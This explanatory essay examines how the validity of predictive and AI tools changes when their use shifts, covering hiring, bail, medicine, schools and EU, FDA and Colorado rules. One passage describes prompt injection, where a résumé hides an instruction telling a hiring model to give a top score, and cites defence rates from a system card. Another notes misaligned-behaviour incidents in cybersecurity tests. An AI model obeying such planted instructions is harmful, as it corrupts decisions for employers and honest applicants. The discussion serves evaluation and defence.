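People will disagree about how much harm each kind of error does. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If we take that literally as a ratio of harms, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Others would object to putting any number on the harm of a wrongful arrest. But a department that acts on matches has to set a threshold, and the formula at least shows what its choice implies about the relative harm of the two errors.

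The formula also requires a probability, and a similarity score of 0.83 is not one. A department could convert scores into probabilities only by recording which past matches were correct.

### What evidence carries over

Some of the old evidence about a tool usually remains useful when its use changes. If a city starts using its plate readers to look for missing people, earlier tests of how often the cameras misread a plate at night still apply, because the cameras and the plates are the same. A test showing that software works on blurred photographs also still applies, as long as the new photographs are blurred in similar ways.

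When a tool's use changes, the failures found in earlier tests are usually a better guide than the successes. A parser that scrambles two-column résumés will keep scrambling them whether a recruiter reads the results or ranks applicants by them. A test that found no failures shows only that nothing in that test triggered one. Evaluators still have to reassess how serious each failure is. A scrambled job title is a nuisance in a summary that someone compares with the original, but it could keep an applicant from getting an interview if the software uses it to rank.

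Evidence can also go out of date when the use stays the same. For *AI Impermanence*, Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 experts about how long an assessment of an AI system stays valid. One of their examples is the software that the grocery delivery company Instacart used to suggest replacements for out-of-stock products. The software's accuracy dropped from 93 to 61 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic abruptly changed what people bought. Such a change in a model's inputs is called data drift. A recent accuracy figure helps to rule out data drift but does not show that anyone has tested the tool for its current purpose.

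Both problems can occur together. Zillow, an American property website, had long published estimates of house prices before it began buying houses. Brecker and colleagues report that its buying algorithm overestimated prices because nobody had adjusted it to a changing market, which cost the company $304 million. Buying also changed which errors mattered. Owners are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so a company may overpay on average for the houses it buys even if its errors average out across all houses.

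The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost because reused software failed outside its tested range. The European rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996, destroying four scientific satellites. Its navigation units ran software that had worked well on Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which cannot be larger than 32,767. The number had always stayed within that limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the conversion failed.

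The backup unit had the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main unit then sent out diagnostic data meant to help engineers understand a fault, but the flight computer treated it as real flight data and used it to steer, swinging the rocket's nozzles.

An inquiry board led by Jacques-Louis Lions found that engineers had knowingly left the conversion unprotected because Ariane 4's flight path gave it a large safety margin. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. Nobody had tested the units with Ariane 5's flight path, although a simulation could have exposed the problem.

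Ariane 5 failed at the first link of the chain, the input, and the failure was obvious. When a new use breaks a later link, the software may still seem to work perfectly, as when a face search on a doorbell video returns a name just as quickly as before.

### The case against retesting everything

Retesting takes time and money, and requiring it after every change could do harm. A hospital might keep using a worse method for a year while it waited for a study of a better one. Brecker and colleagues describe assessment methods that require a new assessment after any change to a system or its surroundings. Under these methods, the assessment of software that keeps learning might never end.

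A small local study can also be less informative than the evidence it is meant to replace. Employers once assumed they had to validate a hiring test separately at every workplace because the results varied so much between them. Researchers who pooled the studies found that, in some fields, much of the variation came from small samples and other statistical problems. If a test's true correlation with job performance is 0.3, a study of 50 hires could easily produce any figure from about 0.02 to 0.53. An employer that relied on its own 50 hires might reject a useful test or put too much faith in it.

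These are good reasons not to start from scratch every time. But the pooled studies examined tests that employers were already using to choose workers, so they support moving a test from one employer to another for the same purpose. They provide much less support for turning a guide to writing emails into a hiring tool, as recruiters have done with Crystal.

A better rule is to identify which links a new use has broken and test those, more thoroughly when mistakes would do more harm. Kane's principle that more ambitious claims need more support also means that a less ambitious use needs less. A police department should not need a new study before it stops making arrests based on face matches and starts treating them only as leads.

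A small test can show that an old figure no longer holds. In the invented example, the department could run 100 doorbell images of people it knows are not in its gallery. At the old false positive rate of 0.3 percent, it would probably get no false matches. At the new rate of 5 percent, it would expect about five, and the chance of getting none would be less than 1 percent. Confirming that the rate is still as low as 0.3 percent would take a larger test, with about 1,000 searches and no false matches needed for 95 percent confidence.

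Some objections would remain even after a perfect retest. Messick distinguished harm caused by a flawed measurement from harm caused by acting on an accurate one, and considered the latter a problem of social policy. Whether to lengthen a defendant's sentence because of an accurate COMPAS score is one such problem.

### What general-purpose models are tested for

A large language model has no single original use, but every evaluation of one has a scope: the tasks, the prompts, the standard for a good answer and any other software that was running with the model. A company can compare a new use with that scope, even if the developer sells the model for almost any purpose.

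Developers often summarize a model's abilities with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's approach to benchmarks, broader conclusions from a score require stronger assumptions and more evidence. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites a harsher criticism by Raji and colleagues, who call it "ultimately dangerous and deceptive" to present a benchmark as general purpose, partly because overstating a model's performance can encourage misuse.

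That criticism goes a little too far. No developer could test a model for every job customers might give it, and general tests do help customers choose a model. If a general test shows that a model often misreads long documents, a customer can rule it out for summarizing insurance claims without running a trial. A model that passes is worth trying on a particular job, but the customer still needs a trial to find out whether it does that job well.

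Developers often state these limits clearly in their own reports, known as system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests built from difficult conversations that earlier models had handled badly. They mainly measure how often the model's answers and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. According to the card, the resulting error rates do not represent average use. In a later update, OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

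Suppose an employer wants to use a model like this to pick applicants for interview. An applicant could hide an instruction in a résumé telling the model to give it a top score, a trick called prompt injection. OpenAI tested the model against attacks hidden in outside material, and it resisted 99.79 percent of them, up from 96.23 percent before. At those rates, if 10,000 applicants tried attacks like those in the tests, about 21 would succeed instead of about 377. The real number could differ because OpenAI generated its attacks with software and applicants might think of others, but the results are useful evidence about an input that a hiring tool will receive.

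The employer also needs to know how often the model would reject people who would have done the job well, and whether those mistakes fall more heavily on some groups. A model developer cannot supply these figures, because they depend on who applies, what the job involves and where the employer sets its cutoff. A general bias test may not show whether groups are affected differently either, because its result can depend on how the model is asked to judge, as it did in David Rozado's experiments.

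A model's safety results can depend on software that a customer does not use. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Fable 5 had become worse in some respects at responding to people who talked about suicide and self-harm, and still had room to improve in some areas of child safety. It largely addressed these problems by changing the system prompt, or standing instructions, that the model receives on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website. A company that builds a counseling app on the same model writes its own system prompt, so the improved results would not automatically apply to its app. The company would have to add similar instructions and test whether they work there.

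Many tests in system cards are about dangers much larger than a bad hiring decision. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 covers evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing severe risks. For the later Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. A model could pose no risk of catastrophe and still be bad at telling which applicants would make good nurses.

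Tests in a particular field are closer to the conditions in which a tool would inform decisions, but they can still fail to cover that use. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes an evaluation in which physicians compared answers to health questions across 3,500 reviews. They rated answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, an earlier OpenAI model, above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access. This is strong evidence that the model can answer patients' questions well. But an insurer deciding whether a patient needs another week of nursing care would give the model medical records and coverage rules instead of a patient's question, and a clear, well-written answer could still lead the insurer to end care too early.

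Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, recommend that an organization write down what matters in its own setting before choosing any measurements. Their example is a publicly owned railway that wants to use AI to screen applicants for safety-critical control-room jobs. Its staff ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, whether people rely on it too much, and who will take the blame for its mistakes. The railway could answer some of these questions from the model's outputs alone, but it would have to watch its recruiters at work to learn whether they simply pick the names at the top of the list.

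The tool uses a general-purpose model, but the railway's written description limits its original use to ranking applicants before interviews and supporting the people who screen them. The system also includes a chatbot that recruiters can question about applicants. If a recruiter asks the chatbot after the interviews which of two finalists to hire, the railway's evaluation of the ranking does not cover the answer.

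## Can an accurate prediction be a bad guide to action?

Predicting what will happen to a person is different from estimating how an action would change the outcome. A school may know which students are likely to drop out but not which of them a tutor could keep in school. Tests of a descriptive tool usually cover only its predictions, so they don't measure how well the tool works when people start using it to decide whom to help, jail or stop paying for.

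### Risk and benefit

Let Y be 1 if a bad outcome happens to someone and 0 if it doesn't. Write Y(0) for the outcome if nobody helps the person and Y(1) for the outcome if somebody does. X stands for what the tool knows about the person, and E for an expected value, or average. The person's risk without help is E[Y(0) | X], the average outcome among people with the same record when nobody helps them. The benefit of helping is

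E[Y(0) | X] − E[Y(1) | X],

which is the expected outcome without the action minus the expected outcome with it.

In an invented example, a program serves 200 people, 100 in each of two groups, and has room to help 100 of them.

| | Risk without help | Risk with help | Bad outcomes prevented by helping all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 58% | 2 |
| Group B | 30% | 10% | 20 |

If the program ranks people by risk, it helps group A and prevents 2 bad outcomes. If it ranks them by benefit, it helps group B and prevents 20. Even choosing people at random would prevent about 11. Ranking by risk can do this badly even when the risk model is perfectly accurate, so improving the model's accuracy would not help.

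*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) compares two students who are likely to leave school, one because of a planned move to another city and the other because they are failing classes. Their risk may be equally high, but help with schoolwork is much more likely to keep the second student enrolled.

Ranking people by risk works well when those at highest risk also benefit most from help, as doctors expect with cholesterol-lowering drugs. But a tool's accuracy in predicting risk can't establish that they do. Each person's record contains the outcome with help or the outcome without it, never both, so estimating the benefit requires comparing similar people who did and did not get help.

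### Predictions that come true because people act on them

Suppose an insurer uses a tool to predict when a patient will leave a nursing home, and stops paying for care on that date. Many patients who can't afford to stay will go home that day, so the forecast will look accurate no matter how sick they were.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give fewer dying patients radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with better prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so they lose it. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center has withdrawn treatment from the patients it helped most.

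A made-up example shows how an accuracy check could miss this. Of 100 patients with slow-growing tumors, 70 live six months with or without radiotherapy. Of 100 with fast-growing tumors, 40 live that long with radiotherapy and 20 without it. A common measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen nonsurvivor, counting ties as half. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the AUC is 0.65. When the new policy withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumors, 20 more patients die within six months, but the AUC rises to 0.75 because the gap in survival between the groups has widened.

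A predictive model can look less accurate because it is useful. If doctors find people at high risk of a heart attack and treat them effectively, fewer of those people have heart attacks, and the warnings look like mistakes. This makes one of the best-known failures in medical AI harder to interpret. Epic, a large health technology company, claimed an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis warning tool, but a 2021 study measured 0.63. Wang and colleagues treat the drop as a failure of prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that a low AUC after deployment can also mean that doctors acted on warnings and helped patients, so the AUC alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

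Checking calibration doesn't solve the problem either. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 30 percent of the people it gives a 30 percent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start acting on it cannot have improved their decisions. Either the doctors treated people as before, or the changes in treatment did not affect outcomes. The proof assumes that the model uses a single yes-or-no fact about each patient and that doctors had previously treated everyone or no one, so it may not fully apply to real hospitals.

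### Learning from data that the tool has changed

Developers often retrain a model on newer data to keep it accurate, but that data may reflect decisions based on the model. In 2020, Juan Perdomo and three colleagues formalized this problem as performative prediction. According to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), they proposed performative stability, in which a model's predictions match the outcomes that result from acting on them.

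A stable model can still do harm. Suppose a lender charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and higher interest causes more defaults. In one group of borrowers, the default rate is 10 percent plus half the rate the lender predicts. If the lender predicts 10 percent, 15 percent default. It retrains the model and predicts 15 percent, and then 17.5 percent default. If it keeps retraining, the prediction and the outcome converge to 20 percent, the solution of p = 0.1 + 0.5p. At that point the predictions are accurate, but half of the defaults happen only because the lender predicted them and charged more interest.

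*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the more extreme result that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it influences, even within many subgroups, and still have the largest possible prediction error once people act on it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* rejects stability as a goal and argues that institutions should stay continuously involved. The lender example supports that view, since an auditor who checked only the final year's predictions would find nothing wrong.

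### Outcomes that nobody gets to see

Sometimes an earlier decision prevents anyone from seeing the outcome. A court can find out whether police rearrest a defendant it released, but not what a jailed defendant would have done. Employers don't learn how well rejected applicants would have worked, and Wang and colleagues note that HireVue trained its models on people whom companies had already hired. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) study this problem, known as selective labels, in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*. Medical researchers call a version of it verification bias, which arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease, typically because doctors already suspect they have it. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces verification bias to a 1983 paper.

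Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. A judge releases 60 who seem calm and have relatives in court, and jails the other 40. Police rearrest six of the 60, so a model trained on the court's records gives everyone with that file a 10 percent risk. If the court relies on that figure and releases all of the next 100 such defendants, the number rearrested could be anywhere from 6 to 46, because the records contain no information about what people like the 40 who were jailed would do if released.

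The judge in this example saw something that was not in the file, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies as a further complication. But De-Arteaga and colleagues explain that standard statistical corrections can fail even when the file contains everything relevant. If judges always jail people with a certain record, there is no data on what people with that record do when released. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose filling some of these gaps using cases in which experts consistently make the same decision. That is reasonable if the experts are right, but it would preserve any mistake they all share.

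D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a set of newer methods that make better use of such incomplete records. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed the methods and demonstrated them on real criminal justice data.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction launched the Dropout Early Warning System. It used more than 40 facts, such as test scores, family income and school size, to estimate each middle school student's chance of finishing high school on time. The department intended it to direct help from the start, so this is not a case of function creep, but researchers have measured both how well it predicted and what effect its labels had.

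In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) studied about 215,000 eighth graders. Nearly 97 percent of the students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83 percent of those labeled moderate-risk and fewer than 70 percent of those labeled high-risk. The scores were too pessimistic, but they generally put students in the right order, with an AUC of 0.80.

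The ordering was less reliable across racial groups. Among students whose true graduation rate was 80 percent, white students had scores of about 35 percent and nonwhite students closer to 60 percent. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore reach white students before nonwhite students who needed help just as much.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect of the labels with a regression discontinuity design, comparing students just above and just below a cutoff. The system labeled students high-risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 3 percentage points, fell below 78.5 percent. Students close to the cutoff were nearly alike, but schools were supposed to give priority to those below it. If graduation rates jump at the cutoff, the label is probably the reason.

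The researchers used 1,888 students within one percentage point of the line, from districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. The high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from a 2-point decrease to an 11.6-point increase. For the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.1.

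These results don't show that the warnings failed. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in each grade, and about 11 percent got the high-risk label. If the label raised each of these students' chances of graduating on time by 4.8 percentage points, about 340 more students in each grade would do so. The ends of the interval correspond to about 140 fewer graduates and 830 more. So even with years of statewide data, the study couldn't distinguish a very valuable program from a useless one. It also measured the effect only for students near the cutoff, who may respond differently from those with much lower scores.

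One possible reason for the unclear benefit is that labeling students doesn't provide them with teaching or counseling. The state published guidance and offered training, but according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it did not prescribe how schools should act on the scores or systematically record what they did. Randomized trials of similar systems elsewhere were also disappointing. In one, with 73 schools and roughly 38,000 students, chronic absence fell slightly after a year, but suspensions and low grades did not. A two-year trial in 41 schools had similar results.

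Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the available data and another on only school and district data, then looked at the 11 percent of students each model rated most at risk. The full model was better at finding future dropouts, since 61 percent of the students in its group graduated on time, compared with 68 percent in the other group. But if help adds 5 percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, helping 100 students from either group produces five more graduates.

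That conclusion depends on help working equally well in both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied between the kinds of student they compared, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference. A program that targeted schools would also miss struggling students in successful schools, but it would allow other kinds of help, such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools accounted for 10 percent of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools or districts "provides a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

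### When a good prediction is enough

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for using machine learning to predict a person's future and deciding what to do about that person on the basis of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples, and studied eight in detail, including COMPAS and HireVue. They argue that seven flaws recur in these tools and that no technical fix removes them:

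- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- The data may measure a poor substitute for the real goal, as when Optum's score used cost in place of medical need.
- The people in the data may differ from those the tool is used on.
- Events in people's lives are hard to predict.
- Error rates may differ between groups.
- People can't effectively contest the decisions.
- People may change their behavior to get a better score.

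Prediction can also narrow the range of actions people consider. A court that tries to predict which defendants will miss a hearing may think mainly about whom to jail, though Wang and colleagues cite research showing that reminders make defendants less likely to miss their court dates.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such tools are presumptively illegitimate, so developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. The evidence for such a broad presumption is uneven. Wang and colleagues chose the eight tools partly because they were consequential and well documented, yet for one, the life insurance tool Velogica, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial. They attribute such gaps partly to companies' secrecy, which is a good reason to demand evidence from developers but a weaker reason to assume that the tools fail.

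*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known case that an accurate prediction can be enough to guide some decisions. It contrasts an official deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought with one who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain, while the second needs only a forecast, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather.

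If π is the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome, the effect of the decision on the payoff is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀).

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct value of acting. It can depend on Y, as an umbrella's value depends on rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The other term is the value of any change the action makes to Y. This term is zero for an umbrella, because carrying one does not affect the rain (∂Y/∂X₀ = 0), but it is the only term that matters for a rain dance.

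Their main example is hip and knee replacement, which is painful and takes months to help the patient. They predicted which Medicare patients would die between one and 12 months after surgery, too soon to benefit much. In a simulation, they reassigned the operations of the riskiest 10 percent to other eligible patients. Across Medicare, this would avert 10,512 futile operations but also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year.

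Wang and colleagues object that almost four people would have to wait for each futile operation averted, and that the model doesn't estimate who would gain most from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated the second objection, finding that signs of need, such as doctor visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk. That finding makes it less likely that the riskiest patients also needed surgery most, but it doesn't measure how much surgery helped them. Kleinberg and colleagues' case is strongest for patients very likely to die soon, and Wang and colleagues accept that their objection is weaker if doctors reallocate only the riskiest 1 percent of operations.

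A prediction is enough to guide action when the action doesn't change the predicted outcome and the value of acting depends mainly on that outcome. Police who use plate readers or face recognition, for example, need accurate predictions and a suitable decision threshold, but they don't need to model how their actions affect the outcome, because searching a car doesn't change what is in the trunk and arresting someone doesn't change who appeared in a security video. A prediction can also be enough when other evidence shows that the people at highest risk gain most from the action. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far when they say they have found no real problem in which the best action can be chosen without modeling cause and effect.

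Wang and colleagues are right that evidence of accuracy doesn't support a decision when the action is meant to change the outcome and people respond to it differently, as with tutoring or nursing care. It is therefore reasonable to make the developer or the agency supply evidence that does. Wang and colleagues accept that this requirement can be less strict when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a vacation.

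Bail has features of both kinds of problem. Jail prevents most crimes a defendant might otherwise commit during that time, so the defendant's risk if released is close to the short-term benefit of detention. But Wang and colleagues cite evidence that setting higher bail can make people more likely to reoffend, and selective labels make the risk uncertain. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that software could greatly improve bail decisions but also call for "unbiased decision counterfactuals", meaning sound estimates of what would have happened under different decisions.

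Researchers who favor algorithms have more recently called for similar evidence. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social returns of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education. They found large benefits at no net cost in every case, but recommended more development and careful evaluation rather than immediate wider use.

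### Testing the recommendation

To test a recommendation, researchers have to compare what happens to people with and without it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers get a model and the rest don't. Randomizing caregivers instead of patients prevents a doctor from applying what they learned from the model to patients in the comparison group. Douglas County did something similar when it gave its child welfare score to randomly chosen teams.

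A trial can also show who benefits. In the example with groups A and B, a larger program could draw lots within each group to decide whom to help. With about 190 people in each of the four sets (A and B, helped and not helped), the trial would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that group B gains more, at the usual 5 percent significance level. Measuring group A's 2-point benefit would take about 9,500 people in each of that group's two sets, but program staff don't need that figure to decide which group to help first.

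Drawing lots is easier to defend when there isn't enough help for everyone. Wang and colleagues suggest partial lotteries, which choose at random among people who meet a minimum standard, as a fairer alternative to prediction. Lotteries also reduce the selective labels problem, because researchers can observe outcomes for people who would have been rejected based on a score. A court shouldn't jail people at random, but it can randomize whether the judge sees a score.

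An agency that plans to give a tool to everyone can introduce it in stages. If ten randomly chosen counties start in January and ten others in July, the counties still waiting in the spring show what would have happened without the tool. With only a before-and-after comparison, the agency could mistake the effect of a new law or a mild flu season for the effect of the tool. A staggered rollout avoids this only if the order is unrelated to how the counties would have fared without the tool. If the most eager counties go first, they might have improved even without it.

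When a tool already has a fixed cutoff, researchers can repeat the Wisconsin comparison without changing how anyone is treated. They need many people close to the cutoff, no other program that starts at the same score, and staff who can't alter scores to move people across it. The result applies only near the cutoff. An insurer might learn that ending payment did little harm to borderline patients, but not how it would affect the sickest ones.

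## When do laws and contracts treat a new use as needing a new assessment?

Few laws mention function creep by name, but several impose duties when a tool's use changes. The trigger may be a new stated purpose, an output's influence on decisions, a new use of personal data, or the use of a model outside the conditions in which it was validated. The duty is not always a new assessment; Colorado's law, for example, mostly requires companies to tell people about a tool rather than test it.

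### A new stated purpose under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act applies many of its strictest duties only to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use its provider (usually the developer or vendor) intends, as specified in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises software as a way to find the best job candidates therefore can't rely on a manual that describes it as a filing aid.

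Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, the check that it meets the Act's requirements, after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, even if they only bought the software.

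Article 6(3) exempts some tools in high-risk fields because they pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for a human assessment. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people by using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their health or performance at work.

Suppose a bank with offices in Frankfurt and Denver buys a tool that uses a language model to condense each job application to one page. If the summaries only restate what applicants wrote, the vendor can plausibly claim the exemption for preparatory work, though it must document its reasons. A year later, the bank's personnel department configures the tool to predict each applicant's performance on a scale from 1 to 10 and rank applicants by score. That is profiling, so the exemption no longer applies. Because the bank chose the new purpose, it becomes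 the provider and must manage the system's risks, test its accuracy, document how it works, provide for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment. For hiring tools, providers carry out this assessment themselves, without outside approval.

The bank may also lack the information it needs. The original vendor normally has to cooperate with the new provider, but it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This exemption gives vendors a reason to include that restriction in their terms.

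A recruiter who simply asks the tool to name the five best applicants is a harder case. The Act does not specify how often recruiters must do this before the bank has changed the tool's purpose. If nobody records the new use, a regulator has little to compare with the vendor's manual. A rule based on stated purposes can therefore burden a company that openly adopts a new use more than one that drifts into it.

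The EU AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments in force by late July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives August 2, 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The European Parliament describes the delay as a way to get standards and support measures ready first. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly delayed those demands without fixing them.

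The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when its duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A tool's use can change while its design stays the same, so the Act may not cover some function creep in older systems.

### Medical software and doctors who go beyond the label

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also starts from intended use. A manufacturer that makes a major change to a device's intended use generally needs a new review before selling it for the new use. The agency infers intent from evidence such as labels, advertisements and the manufacturer's statements. Under a 2021 rule, however, a manufacturer's knowledge that doctors use a device in an unapproved way is not enough to show that the manufacturer intends that use. The FDA also generally does not regulate how doctors practice medicine.

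Stroke software shows how this can leave a gap. The FDA had authorized several programs that flag brain scans with a possible blocked artery so that a specialist sees them sooner. In April 2022 it warned health care providers that some of them might not realize the programs were meant only for prioritizing scans, not for diagnosis. The programs might not examine every vessel in the brain, so a doctor who assumed an unflagged scan was clear could miss a stroke. The FDA could warn doctors, but their use of the software for diagnosis did not require anyone to submit it for a new review.

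Some decision-support software is not a medical device at all. Under a 2016 law, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyzes medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them.

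The last condition concerns what the maker intends, so software may meet it even if doctors never have time to read the reasoning behind a recommendation. In January 2026, the FDA loosened its approach. Its revised guidance said it would generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. The 2016 law also excludes administrative software, including software for determining eligibility for health benefits, so moving a prediction from a clinic to a benefits office can make it less likely to fall under FDA regulation.

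The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan for AI that the manufacturer expects to update. The manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will test them, and what risks they might create. Once the plan is approved, it can make those changes without a new submission. A plan might let a company retrain stroke software for a new type of scanner, but the FDA expects changes under a plan to stay within the device's intended use. Turning the software's priority flag into a diagnosis would therefore need a new review. This approach separates routine updates from changes of purpose only when the manufacturer makes the change.

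### When a score becomes a decision

In the SCHUFA case (C-634/21), the EU's highest court looked at how a bank used a credit score rather than how the score's producer described it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA for more information about the score. SCHUFA argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, made the decision.

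The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a person's credit score, the calculation was itself such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The EU court was also concerned that counting only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to seek an explanation from a bank that didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

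A company can therefore become responsible for a decision because of how its customers behave, even if its software has not changed. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on explicit consent, and they require safeguards. The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before this kind of processing, and a review of the assessment when the risk changes. But SCHUFA may not know how heavily each bank relies on its scores. After the ruling, the company said its scores were important to most customers but not usually decisive. Outsiders could check this only with lenders' records.

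US federal agencies have a similar rule. Under memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. This applies even if an official signs off. Agencies must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. An agency that begins to rely on an AI summary to deny benefits would therefore have to meet these requirements, even if the vendor's description of the tool hasn't changed. Agencies classify their own tools, however, and their chief AI officers can waive requirements. The memo does not cover national security systems or bind local police.

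The same idea appears in rules for particular industries. Medicare forbids plans to end nursing care based on a prediction alone. The suit against Eightfold also depends partly on what employers use the company's scores for.

### Colorado's test of material influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. It will apply from January 1, 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

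The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision in fields such as employment, housing, lending and education. An output does so if it is more than a minimal factor in the decision and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people or by limiting the options. Tools used solely to summarize, organize or translate information for human review of administrative processing are exempt. Tools used to present information for human review are also exempt, but only if they produce no score, ranking or other inference that influences the decision.

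In the bank's Denver office, the original summaries would probably be exempt. Once recruiters use the tool to pick the five best applicants, it is no longer solely summarizing. The law could therefore cover the single request that might escape the EU Act, because its coverage depends on how the output affects the decision.

The bank would then have to notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it would have to describe the tool's role and explain how the applicant can correct wrong personal data and ask for human review. The bank has to offer a review only as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the primary evidence and must not "default to the system output". Applicants can't demand a correction of the score itself.

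None of this requires the bank to check whether the ranking works. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* notes that the new law dropped the earlier version's impact assessments, risk-management programs and duty of reasonable care. Applicants may learn that an untested score counted against them.

Enforcement may also be limited. Only the attorney general can enforce the law's disclosure duties and consumer rights, and companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the law's first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* criticizes the lack of private lawsuits and the exemptions for many likely users. For example, insurers subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms are largely deemed to comply,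 and most of the AI law does not apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy law except in employment decisions.

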